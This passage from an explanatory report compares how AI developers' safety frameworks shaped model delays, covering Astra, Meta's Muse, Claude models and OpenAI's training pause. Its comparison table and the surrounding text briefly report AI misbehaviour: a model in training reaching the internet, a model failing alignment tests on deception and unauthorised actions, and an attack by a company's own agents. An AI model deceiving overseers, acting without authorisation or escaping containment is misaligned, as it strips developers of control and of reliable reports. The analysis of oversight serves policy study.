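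The framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model had no visible effect of its own, because OpenAI described the safeguards in the same post as the designation. If the promise had applied as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical ability, it might have stopped all work on Astra from 7 August until the company had decided what safeguards it needed. Instead, some training and testing continued under the stricter controls.

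### Meta's Muse

Meta has disclosed much less about its own delay. In September 2026 ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He mentioned it while resisting calls for an industry-wide slowdown, so the example supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves.

Meta's February 2025 framework would have required the company to delay releasing a model in its high-risk category until safeguards had reduced the risk. But security concerns can also be about ordinary bugs or theft of the model's weights. Without knowing what the tests found, outsiders can't tell whether Meta was following that rule or finishing the product.

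### The decisions compared

| Case | Trigger and evidence | Decision-maker | Outcome and known cost | Published | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Release; later reported to have reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks | Google, no person named | Released at once; criticism | First model card three weeks later | Alert requires an approved plan, but no delay |
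| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Full assessment; weapons tests inconclusive | Amodei and Kaplan, under the policy | Released with ASL-3 safeguards; extra computing and security work | System card and safeguards report | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Planned release; thousands of new security flaws found | Anthropic's leaders | About 50 organisations given access; general sales forgone | System card and risk assessment | No |
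| Astra, August and September 2026 | Tests and expert attacks showed Critical cyber ability | OpenAI's leaders, under the framework | Released after weeks of delay, with cyber tools restricted | Three posts, then a system card | Safeguards yes; some of the pauses no |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI, no person named | 11 days without frontier training or evaluation | Reason, length and some of the flaws | Re-examination yes; the full pause no |
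| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests; deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI, with Jain as spokesperson | October launch cancelled | Subjects of the failed tests, but no required score | Unclear |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Meta, no person named | Launch delayed | Zuckerberg's statement | Unclear |

In these cases, the steps that developers had to take were mostly less burdensome than those they took voluntarily. Anthropic followed its default with Claude Opus 4 and could still sell the model immediately. It gave up more with Mythos Preview, although its policy didn't require it to. OpenAI's September pause also went well beyond what its framework required, and Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 fits the same pattern.

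One explanation is that developers write binding clauses only where they expect to be able to comply without too much sacrifice. Another is that nobody foresaw the dangers that led to the larger sacrifices. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, and OpenAI took its August measures in response to an attack by its own agents. Both explanations may be true, and there are too few cases to tell them apart.

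### Delays that outsiders don't see

Developers have held models back, but the public mostly learns about the delays that companies choose to announce. Suppose two developers each review ten models, and each has three that are too dangerous to release. The first follows its framework and holds back all three. The second holds back only one of its three, which was running late and would have sold badly. If each company announces a single delay, their public records look the same, even though the second has released two dangerous models.

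Secrecy can also make a developer look worse than it is. A company might quietly abandon a model early because its staff know it would fail the review. The framework would then have changed what the company did, but there would be no public decision to count.

The announcement of a delay does not establish its cause either. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely for further safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report, quotes him as saying that the company could not recall the weights after release. That is a good reason for care, and OpenAI's framework treats the release of weights as an occasion for review. But the company had already postponed the model once that summer, after what Altman called an unexpected and amazing result. A vice-president also said the company wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect. OpenAI released the model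 on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second postponement. Safety, quality and the framework could each have contributed to the delay.

Outside pressure complicates the 2026 cases in the same way. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Florida's Attorney General was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI's leaders might have shelved the model even if they had no framework, or released it without the outside scrutiny.

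Short reviews are even harder to see than unannounced delays, because a company can rush a review, publish the result and still keep its promise. Its framework will then appear to have worked as intended. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, relaying an April 2025 Financial Times report, says that some OpenAI testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that it had automated much of the work and tested versions close to the final one.

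A review would be more convincing evidence if its standard were fixed in advance and its result led the developer to give up a profitable release while facing no lawsuit or recent incident. The Claude Opus 4 review meets the first condition, since Anthropic had published its default before the tests. But the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic never had to choose between following that default and selling the model.
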